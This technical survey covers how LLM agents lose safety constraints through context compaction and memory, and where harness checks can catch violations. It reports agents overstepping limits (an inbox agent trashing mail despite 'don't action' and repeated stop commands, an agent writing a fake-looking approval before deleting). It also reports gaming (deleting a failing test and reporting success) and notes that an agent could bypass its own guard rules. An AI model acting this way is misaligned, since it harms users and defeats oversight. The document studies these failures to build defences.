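# Runtime monitoring and re-enforcement of safety constraints in LLM agents

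## Agents, constraints and where a check can sit

An LLM agent is a large language model that runs in a loop, reading a body of text called the context, proposing an action and receiving the result. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles the context, carries out the actions and stores whatever has to last between sessions. People who give work to an agent usually attach conditions, called constraints, such as showing them every email before it goes out or leaving the production database alone. Runtime monitoring means checking, while the agent works, whether its actions still respect these constraints. It is needed because an agent can comply with a constraint at the start of a task and break it an hour later.

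OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and can manage an inbox, run programs and connect to chat apps (Krebs on Security, 2026). In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked it to go through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started trashing mail anyway. Willison (2026), a software developer who reposted Yue's account, describes her screenshot of the chat. Between 6:01 and 6:03 pm she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", while the agent kept issuing commands, one of them under the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed the processes there.

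Nearly everything known about the incident comes from Yue. She attributed it to compaction, in which a harness replaces older parts of a full context with a summary. By her account, the workflow had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and "during the compaction, it lost my original instruction". Her explanation is plausible. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same failure in a simulated inbox, where an agent deleted mail without approval in none of 100 sessions before compaction and in 30 of 100 after it. But the screenshot can't confirm her explanation, because it shows commands and messages, not the summary that supposedly dropped the instruction.

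In a reply reproduced in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue wrote that she had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find from the agent's files, that she might have missed something, and that she had not yet worked this part out. When she later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, its answer began "Yes, I remember. And I violated it," as quoted in Landymore's *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*. This is poor evidence that the instruction was still in the agent's context when it acted, because her question had already mentioned the instruction and a model can write a fluent account of its earlier conduct whatever its context held at the time. Still, no public evidence rules out that the instruction survived and the agent acted against it.

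Reports also disagree about the damage. The agent's message referred to hundreds of emails "bulk-trashed and archived", which a user can usually undo. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that thousands of messages vanished. In *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, Ahmed (2026) quotes the researcher Kate Crawford telling a conference that the agent had deleted "her entire inbox". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete. None of these sources cites a count from the mailbox.

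### One turn of the loop

The inbox assistant that Wang and colleagues built for their simulation has five tools: list emails (up to 25 at a time, with their full text), read an email, move one to the trash, send one, and look up a contact. The mailbox holds 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), and the harness compacts the context once it passes 100,000 tokens. The owner asks for suggestions on what to delete and tells the assistant not to act until she says so. The software carries out the assistant's deletion requests without an approval step.

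Harnesses let developers attach their own code at fixed points in the loop, called hooks. A check can sit at seven places in one turn of the inbox assistant.

1. User input. The owner's message reaches the harness. A check can pick out a new constraint and store it separately, or act on a command to stop before the model reads it. Commenters told Yue that OpenClaw's code handles a plain "stop" in this way, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. If they were right, her longer messages may have reached the model as ordinary text.

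2. Context assembly. The harness puts together what the model will see: standing instructions, the conversation so far or its summary, and anything it loads from memory. A check can confirm that the approval constraint is still there and put it back if not. Harnesses differ in how far they allow this. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* documentation lists hooks that observe or annotate compaction, while a hook in Docker's agent software can replace the generated summary outright.

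3. Proposed tool call. The model produces a structured request, such as a deletion with a message's identifier. Nothing has happened to the mailbox yet. OpenClaw lets a hook rewrite the request, block it or demand approval. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, the corresponding hook returns "allow", "deny", "ask" or "defer"; the last of these ends the turn so that the call can resume later.

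4. Tool result. The text of 25 emails comes back. A check can remove suspicious content before the model reads it, or append a reminder of the constraint. It cannot bring back an email that the previous step deleted.

5. Memory write. The assistant saves a note for later sessions, perhaps that the owner wants newsletters gone. A check can compare the note with what she wrote, which was that she wanted suggestions.

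6. Message to another agent. Suppose the assistant passes the newsletters to a second agent for unsubscribing. A check can make sure that the approval constraint travels with the task and that private mail does not.

7. Final answer. The assistant presents its list. A check can still withhold or edit the text, which helps against a leak to whoever reads it and does nothing for the mailbox.

These places overlap in practice because agents often write to memory or contact other agents through tool calls, so a single hook may cover several of them. For irreversible actions, the proposed tool call matters most because it is the last point at which a check can prevent harm. However, a check on a proposed deletion requires information about whether the owner approved it. If that information existed only in a part of the conversation that the harness has since summarised, the check has no better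 information than the agent, so it needs its own record of approvals.

### Where a constraint can live

Wang and colleagues define a side constraint as a requirement or preference from the user that governs how a system carries out a task, and that holds until the user revises or revokes it or its scope ends. Their example is a request to email Sarah that the user will be late, "but show me the draft before sending anything from now on". Sarah still needs an email if the constraint is lost, so the loss easily goes unnoticed. If a summary omits the constraint but keeps the goal and the progress made so far, the agent can keep working and nothing looks missing from outside.

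A constraint can sit in several places, and these differ in who can alter it.

| Place | Who or what can change it | The approval constraint in that place |
|---|---|---|
| Trained behaviour | The model's developer, through further training | A general tendency to ask before destructive steps |
| System prompt (standing instructions at the start of the context) | The harness's developer, authors of add-ons, and the user through configuration files | "Never delete mail without approval" |
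| Conversation | The user, by writing; the harness, by compacting | Yue's request to wait |
| Memory file | The user, and usually the agent | A saved note that the owner must approve deletions |
| Program code | Whoever maintains the harness | A deletion fails unless the harness holds a record of approval |

Training applies to all users and can't account for a particular user's inbox. The system prompt is more specific, but its text can come from many sources. OpenClaw builds it from a base prompt, the instructions of installed skills (add-on packages for particular jobs), files loaded at the start, and overrides for the individual run. A user who wants to know which instructions are in force may therefore have to search for them, as Yue did for stray "be proactive" lines.

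Her instruction was in the conversation, the only part that compaction routinely rewrites. After the incident, the agent saved the approval requirement to a file named MEMORY.md, whose contents, Tom's Hardware notes, survive compaction. This is an improvement, but the agent that broke the constraint now manages the file that records it.

Program code is the firmest of the five. The harness can keep a set *A* of message identifiers that the owner has approved for deletion, let only her messages add to *A*, and block the deletion of any message not in *A*. This is a rule, meaning a constraint in a form that a program can check, and it gives the same result whatever the summary has lost. The rule still needs protection from the agent. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) describes agents with access to the computer's files and command line, and an agent with that much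 access may be able to edit the rule or bypass it. Many constraints are also hard to write as rules. For example, a program has no obvious way to test whether an email is "obviously out-dated", a phrase from the simulated owner's request.

### Constraint drift

A constraint can thus stay written down somewhere and yet stop making any difference to what the agent does. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, call this constraint drift, and define it as the loss of a safety-critical constraint's "operational force" over the course of a run. A constraint has that force when it meets four conditions:

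- it is available at the point of action;
- it is attached to the authority under which the agent proposes the action;
- the system can check it against what the action would actually do;
- someone can reconstruct afterwards how it applied.

Drift begins when any of the four conditions weakens. Li and colleagues write about systems of several agents, but the definition applies equally well to a single inbox assistant. Availability fails if the summary omits the instruction to wait. Authority fails if permission to read the mailbox becomes, in practice, permission to empty it. The condition about effects is harder to meet than it looks, because Yue's agent worked through typed commands to a mail program, and a rule that watched only for a tool named "delete email" would have missed every one of them. Reconstruction fails if the log lists deleted messages without the approval behind each one,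 since no one can then tell from the log whether the agent was entitled to delete them.

Li and colleagues sort drift into five modes, according to where in the system the constraint weakens. Their examples come from coding agents:

- Memory drift: the system omits a constraint or retrieves it imprecisely. "Do not delete outside auth", where "auth" is the folder with the login code, becomes "clean up irrelevant files".
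- Authority drift: the scope of a delegated task widens. An agent with a read-only inspection to do ends up editing the live system's configuration.
- Information-flow drift: sensitive content crosses into a message, a memory or a tool call. A secret access key turns up in a note from one agent to another.
- Accountability drift: the log records an action without the evidence that would justify it, such as a file deletion that nobody can later show to have had authorisation.
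- Utility-induced drift: the agent does better at the task by treating the constraint as a cost. It deletes a failing test and reports success.

The five modes overlap, and Li and colleagues offer them as a diagnostic aid, not a closed classification. Their main argument against relying on a check of the final answer is that the finished work can look fine in all five. To support this, they replayed 4,979 recorded runs of multi-agent systems that handled private data. A filter on the final output cut the leak rate in that output from 27.2% to 2.9%, but the rate in messages between agents stayed at 68.8%. The replay provides evidence only on information flow and accountability. For delegation and utility-induced drift, which it did not test, the paper offers an argument with examples. Its proposed remedy, Constraint State Governance, keeps constraints as signed records outside the conversation.

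Drift differs from prompt injection in that it doesn't need an attacker, since compaction alone can lose a constraint. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model takes them for legitimate ones. A planted email that reads like the owner's approval could make the approval constraint ineffective, just as compaction could, and a monitor at the deletion step would check the same forbidden call in either case.

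Reward hacking is a different fault, in which a system scores well on the measure used to train or evaluate it without doing what the measure's designers wanted. The problem there is the objective, whereas in drift someone stated the right constraint and the system failed to preserve it. The distinction is less clear for the deleted test. Most people would call it reward hacking, and it counts as drift only if someone had told the agent to leave the tests alone.

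### Detecting, restoring and enforcing

Work on this problem covers three tasks that are easily confused. Detection decides whether a proposed or completed step breaks a constraint. Restoration puts a constraint back into the agent's context if the constraint still applies. Enforcement determines whether the harness blocks the action, repairs it or asks a person once a check has found a violation. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), similarly separates verifying whether a plan satisfies a safety property from enforcing the property when the plan does not. It adds an earlier task, specification, which turns what people want into something a system can check.

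A system can do any one of these jobs without the others. A monitor that only writes to a log would have recorded Yue's deletions without preventing them. A harness can repeat the instruction after every compaction without detecting anything, but the agent may still disregard the reminder. Blocking works without the agent's cooperation, but an agent that no longer has the constraint in its context cannot know why its call failed and may try another way to do the same thing. It is unclear whether compaction dropped Yue's instruction or the agent acted against it. A block that covered typed commands as well as named tools would have protected her mail in either case, whereas restoring the instruction would have helped only if compaction had dropped it.

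## How constraints are lost in long histories and summaries

### In the context but no longer followed

An agent can break a constraint whose full text is still in its context. Studies of compaction have to account for this, because an agent that breaks a constraint after a summary might have broken it without one. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) tested whether agents break prohibitions, such as a ban on bullet points, sooner than positive duties, such as quoting an incident number in every reply, while the instructions are still in context.

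In Gamage's simulation, an agent investigates a web application whose cache connections keep timing out. At turn 2, it reads a policy file with five prohibitions and three duties. All eight concern formatting, so a program can score them by matching text. Scripted requests follow until turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, when the user asks for a detailed write-up of the incident, which Gamage scored. Gamage ran 4,416 trials on 12 models. Contexts peaked at about 35,000 tokens, well within the models' context windows, so the policy file remained in context throughout.

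Mistral Large 3 followed a ban on bullet points in 73% of write-ups at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, but it quoted the incident number every time. Qwen 3.5's compliance with the ban fell from 60% to 10%, and it also always quoted the number. Gemma 4 31B followed almost every constraint at every turn tested.

Gamage's preferred explanation is "attention dilution", in which a prohibition has to override a habit in every reply while a growing amount of later text competes with the policy file for the model's attention. Gamage also takes seriously the possibility that the model copies its earlier replies. A reply that quotes the incident number gives the model an example to copy, but a reply without bullet points doesn't. If the model lapses even once, the bulleted reply stays in the history as an example of the wrong format. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations,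 and commercial models don't expose the attention weights needed to test the first one directly.

Mistral's compliance with the bullet ban at turn 5 also dropped from 73% to 50% when Gamage added descriptions of 20 cloud tools, about 10,000 tokens of text. In two other models, filler of similar length reduced compliance much less than the tool descriptions did, so the content of the surrounding text seems to matter as well as its length.

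These results are too narrow to support the general claim that "prohibitions fade and duties persist". Mistral's compliance fell sharply for only two of the five prohibitions, the bans on bullet points and code blocks; it followed the other three in at least 87% of write-ups at every depth. Qwen neglected one of its duties, adding a tag at the end of each reply, in more than half of its write-ups. Gamage has results for individual constraints from only four models. The two bans that faded both forbid formatting that models use by habit in technical write-ups, and the strength of that habit may explain the drop as much as the word "never" does. Gamage argues that "never disclose internal service hostnames" has the same structure as the bullet ban, but did not test any constraint of that kind. The bullet result may not apply to such constraints, because developers train models to protect secrets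 but not to avoid bullets.

Over shorter conversations, Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, found almost no decline on average in how well models followed a constraint. They stated a lasting constraint, continued with related questions, and split the conversation into two copies at turns 3, 5, 7, 10 and 12. They asked the next question in one copy and asked the model to restate the constraint in the other, so that the memory test could not act as a reminder. Across seven models, the share of replies that answered the question and respected the constraint was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. The share varied far more between models, from 62.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 100% for DeepSeek-v4-Flash. In 88.6% of the failures, the model could still restate the constraint when asked. An agent's ability to restate an instruction is therefore weak evidence that it will follow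 it.

The effect is larger in much longer histories. Wang and colleagues put a constraint in the first user message of a 100,000-token history and asked gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to choose between a reply that respected the constraint and one that broke it. Without the constraint, the model chose the compliant reply 46% to 51% of the time, about chance. With the constraint in the full history, it did so 59% to 71% of the time. When the researchers instead placed the constraint after a short summary, right before the question, the figure rose above 93%. Two smaller models barely responded to the distant constraint (one went from 44.5% to 45.7%). Keeping the whole history would therefore not have protected these constraints, even in a model with room for it.

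### What compaction does, step by step

The harness keeps count of the tokens in the history *H* and starts compaction when length(*H*) ≥ α*L*, where *L* is the length of the context window and α is a set fraction. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, put the usual trigger at 90% to 95% of the window; Wang and colleagues used about 80%.

The harness then sends the history to a summariser, usually the same model that is doing the task, with an instruction to condense it. Anthropic's default instruction, as Wang and colleagues reproduce it, asks for anything that would help the work continue, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc.", and does not mention constraints. OpenClaw's prompt, which comes from a project called Pi, has seven headings, including one for constraints and preferences.

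Next, the harness replaces the old history with the summary. The agent continues from the system prompt, the summary and, in some harnesses, the last few messages. In tests by Wang and colleagues, histories of 100,000 tokens were on average 182 times as long as the summaries that replaced them. Longer histories hardly lead to longer summaries. With Anthropic's prompt, gpt-oss-120b wrote about 670 tokens for a 10,000-token history of tool use and about 860 for one ten times longer. The model therefore has to fit ten times as much material, including any one-sentence constraint, into nearly the same space.

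On a long task, the history is summarised repeatedly. Each new summary covers the previous summary plus the work done since, so if one summary leaves out a constraint and nobody has restated it, the next summariser cannot recover it. If every round kept a constraint with a probability of 90%, the constraint would survive four rounds 66% of the time and ten rounds 35% of the time.

Some harnesses shorten the history without summarising it, either by dropping the oldest messages or by clearing old tool results and keeping the surrounding conversation. Dropping messages by age is certain to remove an early constraint unless someone has repeated it.

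Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Ghost in the Context*, gives a name to the property that all these methods put at risk. Policy-carriage integrity means that every trusted constraint that applies to the coming action is present in the context just before that action, still forbids everything it originally forbade, and still refers to the same people, objects and conditions. It can fail in three ways. Take the constraint "do not delete release artifacts unless verification Z succeeds":

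- Eviction: the constraint is missing from the context.
- Semantic weakening: the context holds a looser version, such as "cleanup artifacts when appropriate", which permits deletions that the original forbade.
- Misbinding: the wording survives but now governs something else. If the original said "this repository", and the summary has since moved on to another one, the agent may protect the wrong files.

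A version stricter than the original does not count as a security failure in this scheme, though it can stop the agent from doing permitted work. Santos-Grueiro found the least evidence for misbinding.

Santos-Grueiro replayed recorded histories from two agent frameworks, AutoGen and OpenHands, through their own context managers to see when constraints are evicted or weakened. Pressure is the number of tokens competing for a place in the context divided by the number that fit. A constraint in the protected system prompt survived at every pressure up to 3. When the same constraint was in an early ordinary message, AutoGen's token-limited manager kept it in 15% of cases at a pressure of 0.5 and in none from 0.75 upwards. OpenHands kept it in full below a pressure of 1; at that point its rolling manager evicted it and its summarising manager weakened it. Santos-Grueiro imposed these pressures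 artificially. Pressure in the original recordings never rose above 0.113, so the replay shows what the software does with a full context but doesn't measure how often contexts fill up.

### From a lost constraint to a broken one

The replay examines only the context, not what the agent does next. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) also tests whether the agent's tool calls break the constraint. Each of its nine tasks begins with a constraint, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. Harmless work follows, and then a request that the agent can fulfil in the obvious way only by breaking the constraint, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer. A program checks the resulting tool call for violations, so no model has to judge them. Chen ran 1,323 episodes on seven models under seven conditions. Three of the conditions isolate the effect of compaction, with 27 episodes per model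 in each.

| Model | Violations with no constraint given | Constraint visible | After one compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

Agents that had never received the constraint (first column) violated it 47% of the time. One compaction raised the violation rate from zero to roughly two thirds of that baseline. DeepSeek and Kimi violated the constraint more often after compaction than when they had never received it. Chen suggests that a summary which lists the forbidden email as pending work makes it look routine. That may be right, but DeepSeek's difference is 16 of 27 episodes against 10 of 27, which could be chance.

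Chen also has good evidence that the missing text caused the violations. Across compacted contexts from the original five models, agents never violated the constraint in the 90 that kept it, but violated it in 38% of the 315 that lost it. Contexts that lose a constraint might also differ in other ways, so Chen edited summaries by hand for GLM-5.1. The model broke the constraint 60% of the time when it was removed, but never when it was put back into the same summary. It also never broke the constraint when given the full history of 5,900 tokens, which rules out length as the cause at that scale.

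#### Who wrote the summary

Chen tested whether GLM's good behavior as an agent explained its perfect score after compaction by having one model write the summary and another act on it. The test used the five tasks with company-specific constraints and ran 15 episodes for each pairing.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
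| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM violated the constraint in 53% of episodes when it worked from a summary by DeepSeek or Claude, so its good record came from its own summaries. The summariser matters more than the agent, but the agent still makes a large difference once the constraint is lost. Chen therefore overstates the result in concluding that violations track the summariser and not the agent. Averaged over the agents, the violation rate ranges from 9% with GLM's summaries to 60% with DeepSeek's. Averaged over the summaries, it ranges from 29% when Claude acts to 55% when DeepSeek acts.

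Violation rates also depend on the software around the summariser. With the summarising component of LangMem, a memory library for agents, GLM's violations rose to 70% of 20 episodes. DeepSeek reached 95% with the same component and 100% with an AutoGen buffer that drops old messages. Shorter summaries also lose the constraint more often. As Chen cut the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that preserved the constraint fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Repeated compaction is a more realistic danger, since a working harness would allow far more than 15 words. After four rounds of compaction, violations reached 78%.

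Chen also found that hostile content in the material an agent reads can make a summary omit a constraint.

#### Where the constraint came from and what it forbids

Chen gave three of the models the same constraint through different channels. Compaction did not raise the violation rate when the constraint was in the system message, because the harness does not compact that message. It raised the rate by 50 percentage points when the constraint was a standing instruction from the user, 45 when it came from memory and 33 when it came from a tool result. Preserving the system message therefore does not protect a condition that a user states halfway through a conversation.

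The content of the constraint mattered nearly as much. Five of Chen's nine tasks use company policies that a model could not infer, such as writing emails only in English or keeping purchases under $100. Compaction raised violations of these policies by 50 points on average. The other four tasks use norms that models learn in training, such as refusing to reveal a customer's social security number or to disable audit logging, and compaction raised violations of these by only 6 points.

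An agent that refuses to disclose a social security number even without an instruction will keep refusing after the instruction disappears, whatever the summary contains. The 6 points therefore do not show that summaries preserve safety norms better. For the same reason, a developer who tests compaction with well-known dangerous requests will find few problems. The constraints most at risk are local ones, which exist only in the conversation.

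Chen's episodes are short and end with a request designed to conflict with the constraint. The inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues, modelled on the Yue incident, is closer to ordinary use because the user says only a neutral phrase such as "Keep going" after compaction. Of the 100 sessions, 30 included deletions after compaction, but the sessions are not fully independent because they come from 20 summaries, each continued with five different phrases. Only five of the 20 summaries kept the instruction to wait, even though the summariser used the OpenClaw prompt, which has a heading for constraints. In one case, the summary changed the task to deleting promotional and spam mail, and the agent then deleted ten emails.

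Deletions occurred in 28 of the 75 sessions without the instruction (37%) and in two of the 25 that still had it (8%). The 37% happens to be close to Chen's 38%. In both experiments, most agents that had lost a constraint did not break it before the test ended.

### Why estimates of retention range from 17% to 81%

Wang and colleagues extended the inbox test into a larger evaluation called CONPACT. They wrote 15 constraints, from "Never include my name in your replies or in any tool call" to "Reply in bullet points only", and inserted them into long chat, tool-use and web-research histories. After compaction, they used a model to judge whether the summary still included the constraint. Its judgments matched a human's on all 50 summaries they checked. On average, the compactors kept 17% of the constraints.

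The 17% average is a poor forecast for any particular harness because results varied widely across the eight compactors and between types of history. Two of the compactors do not write summaries. One keeps the last five turns, the other deletes words that it scores as unimportant, and both kept almost none of the constraints. GPT-5.4-mini with the OpenClaw prompt kept 98% of constraints in research histories but 6.7% in chat histories.

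Retention on tool-use histories reached about 90% at 10,000 tokens and fell as the history grew. With gpt-oss-120b and the OpenClaw prompt, retention was 36% for a constraint in the first user message, 57% in the middle and 80% in the last message before compaction. Wang and colleagues attribute this to distance from the summarising instruction at the very end. In support of this explanation, halving the history raised retention a good deal for early constraints but hardly at all for late ones. Writing "This is an important constraint" before the constraint raised retention from 24% to 38% in the same set-up.

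Salle and colleagues got a much higher figure from SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between programmers and coding agents. They took 44 sessions in which compaction had occurred and used one model to list the constraints that the user had stated and that still applied, 269 in all. They then used a model to judge whether the next summary preserved each one, and 81% were judged to have survived. With a second judge model from another company, the figure was about 75%.

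Summaries dropped only 6.2% of feature requirements (statements of what to build), but 35.9% of process instructions, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% of scope exclusions, such as leaving a certain file alone. Wang and colleagues would mostly not count feature requirements as constraints, because removing one changes the task itself. Excluding them lowers the overall figure from 81% to 74%, which narrows the gap with CONPACT only slightly.

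The compactors probably explain more of the difference. The SWE-chat sessions come from Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, while most of the CONPACT figures come from smaller open-weight models. GPT-5.4-mini, the only proprietary model in CONPACT, did better than the open-weight models on every kind of history, at least with the more suitable of its two prompts.

The way Wang and colleagues built the histories must also have lowered retention. Each chat history in CONPACT joins 128 separate conversations on average, and the constraint is in the first. A summariser could reasonably treat a remark from 127 conversations ago as out of date. A programmer's request to leave a file alone, by contrast, is part of the current task and may come shortly before the compaction.

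Stitching cannot be the only cause, though. Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real GitHub issues, using unbroken recordings of agents working on those issues, and no compactor kept more than 28.6%. GPT-5.4-mini was not in that test. Most of these constraints came from paragraphs with words such as "don't" or "never", so many are probably the kind most often lost in SWE-chat sessions. The two judges also used different standards. Salle and colleagues accepted a constraint that the summary clearly implied, whereas Wang and colleagues required a stated instruction. Nobody has run both judges on the same summaries, so the size of the effect of this difference is unknown.

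Instructions about how to work were among the worst-preserved types of constraint in both CONPACT and SWE-chat, and in CONPACT they were the worst on average.

#### Prohibitions over many compactions

Salle and colleagues examined prohibitions more closely in ProgramBench, a benchmark in which an agent rebuilds an existing program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. The first message contains three constraints against cheating. The agent must not copy the original program into its submission, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. The summary replaces the whole history, so the constraints survive only if the summary includes them. The summarising prompt contains an explicit instruction to include "constraints, or preferences that should persist".

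The first summary nevertheless left out 0.92 of the three on average, the tenth left out 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Models differed widely. Over all its summaries, GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73, while GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. At the lowest compaction threshold, Codex compacted about 28 times per run and Opus about five times, so the later averages come largely from Codex, which omits the most overall. Part of the rise must therefore reflect the changing mix of models, although repeated summarising would also produce a rise.

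Salle and colleagues argue that constraints are lost because a summariser keeps what the agent needs to continue, and the agent needs constraints "only to continue correctly". The agent can also recover much of what a summary leaves out. It can read its half-finished program on disk to find out what it has built, but no file there records that the internet is off limits. This fits the SWE-chat pattern, in which feature requirements survive but scope exclusions are often lost.

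Because of the same asymmetry, developers can overlook the problem. For two models with context windows of about a million tokens, scores on the benchmarks barely changed whether compaction happened at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. Anyone who judged a compaction method only by task scores would have missed that the summaries were losing the constraints.

### Retention and compliance are separate measurements

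The retention figures above describe text and don't show whether the agent then does something forbidden. Santos-Grueiro's behavioural test is a reason not to assume that it will. The test held the model, the tools, the token budget and a neutral final request fixed, and varied the material around them. In 90 completed runs on five models, no agent proposed an unsafe action, although a tool for the forbidden action was available in every run. The agents completed the task safely in 60 runs, produced malformed output in 21 and refused needlessly in nine.

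The policy was missing or damaged in only 20 of the 90 runs, so the absence of violations is weaker evidence than the full count suggests. If those 20 runs were independent, a true violation rate of 14% would still produce no violations about 5% of the time. The tool descriptions also contained indirect hints about the policy in all 90 runs, so the agents always had some information about it.

Even so, a violation rate like Chen's 38% would almost certainly have shown up in 20 runs. The results probably differ because of the final request. Chen's user asks for the forbidden act itself, such as emailing the outside lawyer, and only the constraint rules it out. Santos-Grueiro's user asks for something neutral, such as finishing the cleanup, which the agent can do safely without knowing the policy. The inbox experiment falls between the two. "Keep going" authorises nothing, but after a summary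 that described the job as deleting mail, an agent could take it as an order to delete.

Salle and colleagues checked for violations after compaction in their own data. In ProgramBench runs with no violations before the first compaction, agents broke a constraint after 23 of the 3,940 cases in which the latest summary had omitted it (0.6%), and after 3 of the 1,040 in which the summary had kept it (0.3%). In SWE-chat, agents violated 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that became relevant again (29%), compared with 26 of 137 preserved ones (19%). Both differences are in the expected direction but small enough to be due to chance. A simple count of rule-breaking runs could mislead, because in 10 of Claude Opus 4.6's 12 such runs on ProgramBench, the first violation came before any compaction, so no summary can have caused it.

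A missing constraint often does no harm because the situation it covers never arises again, as with half of the dropped constraints in SWE-chat. In other cases the agent's ordinary behaviour already satisfies the constraint. On the GitHub constraints, the summarising compactors kept less than 29%, yet the model that continued from their summaries chose the compliant answer 83% to 86% of the time, compared with 93% to 94% when the researchers added the constraint back. Ordinary behaviour will not satisfy an unusual instruction that goes against what the agent would otherwise do, and users often give instructions for that reason.

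In the inbox experiment, agents also did the opposite and broke a constraint that was present. Wang and colleagues repeated the 100 continuations with the instruction to wait restated in the first message after compaction. The number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. In one of the 13, the agent wrote a statement resembling the owner's approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool in the same step, and eight emails had been deleted by the end of the session.

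## How persistent memory loses or alters constraints

When an agent keeps a constraint in persistent memory, as Yue's did after the inbox incident, the constraint depends on steps other than the summary. A model decides whether to save it and how to word it. The memory system stores the note, may later merge it with others (consolidation), and has to retrieve or load it in a future session.

Suppose a user sorting mail with an assistant says "ask before deleting", and means the rule to apply everywhere. The assistant saves "Email preference: user approves deletions". Three weeks later she writes "free up space on my laptop". The memory system searches for notes similar to this request and returns some about her disk and photo library, but not the one about deletions. The assistant then deletes a folder of old project files without asking, although it can still quote her rule correctly if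 she asks about it.

The note was narrower than what she said, and the search didn't return it. Fixing only one fault would not have saved the folder, because a note about email gives the assistant no reason to ask about project files, and a correctly worded note has no effect if it never reaches the context.

### Writing, merging and ageing

The assistant might also never have saved the constraint. Claude Code's auto memory, for example, keeps notes for later sessions. It saves a remark when the user asks it to remember something. Otherwise the model judges whether the information would be useful in a future conversation, so a user who just says "don't touch the billing folder" can't count on Claude Code saving the instruction. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) warns that the model may also generalise a preference too far, and that entries are not reviewed before the agent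 uses them.

Consolidation can change how much authority a statement carries. Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, test this with statements that give the agent no permission to act. A consolidated memory may omit such a statement, preserve its limited authority, or upgrade it into something the agent may act on. For example, a colleague's remark that the old backups could probably go might be stored as "old backups can be deleted", which records a permission that nobody gave.

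Many systems also have to choose between entries that conflict. Keeping the newest one works when the user has changed her mind, but it also lets a later false entry replace a valid constraint. Age is a poor guide to whether a constraint still applies, because a constraint holds until someone revokes it. Claude Code records when it wrote a note and keeps the file until the user or the model deletes it, so "No deployments this week" can still load a month later.

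### Notes that retrieval misses

In *Keep It InMind*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) measured the retrieval failure with 125 pairs, each consisting of a personal fact and a later request that doesn't mention it. In one pair, a user with a tree-nut allergy asks for a recipe for macarons, which normally contain almond flour. Thirty-eight other sessions of conversation separated the fact from the request.

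GPT-5-mini took a relevant fact into account in 84.0% of its answers when the fact was in its context, but in at most 14.4% when it relied on one of six memory systems. The systems had stored the fact and answered direct questions about it correctly 76% to 100% of the time. For indirect requests, however, the fact reached the model's context at most 12% of the time.

The 14.4% figure comes from hard cases and doesn't represent everyday use. The researchers discarded 700 of 1,000 candidate pairs because the fact and the request looked too similar. "Ask before deleting" is closer in meaning to "free up space" than an allergy is to macarons, so a good retriever might have found the instruction, though filing it under email makes that less likely.

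A much simpler design raised the score to 68.8%. A model maintained a profile of at most 200 lines, and the software put the whole profile into the context before every request. MemoryOS, one of the six memory systems, also keeps a visible profile, but it scored only 14.4% because the decisive fact rarely got into the context. So a visible profile helps only if it contains the right entries. Standing constraints are good candidates for inclusion because nobody can list in advance the requests they will apply to.

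### What Claude Code reloads after compaction

Claude Code uses both designs. At the start of a session it loads CLAUDE.md, a file of human-written instructions, and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of MEMORY.md, the index of the model's own notes. The detailed notes are in separate files, which the model opens when it decides it needs them. A constraint in one of those files can go unread for much the same reason as the email note, although here a language model chooses what to read, whereas retrieval of the email note depended on a similarity score.

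When compaction replaces the conversation, the harness reloads some of this material from disk. The table is based on Anthropic's documentation and on Soldani, who checked the handbook against that documentation on 12 November 2026.

| Where the constraint is | After compaction |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Unchanged |
| CLAUDE.md in the project's main folder; rules not tied to file paths | Reloaded from disk |
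| Auto memory index | Reloaded from disk |
| CLAUDE.md in a subfolder; rules tied to file paths | Absent until the agent next opens a matching file |
| Skills already in use | Reloaded, but cut to a length limit; the oldest go first if the total is too long |
| Other files the agent has read or edited | Up to five come back, most recently modified first; a file over 5,000 tokens comes back only as a path |
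| Conversation | Only what the summary kept |
| Hooks | Unaffected, because they run as code |

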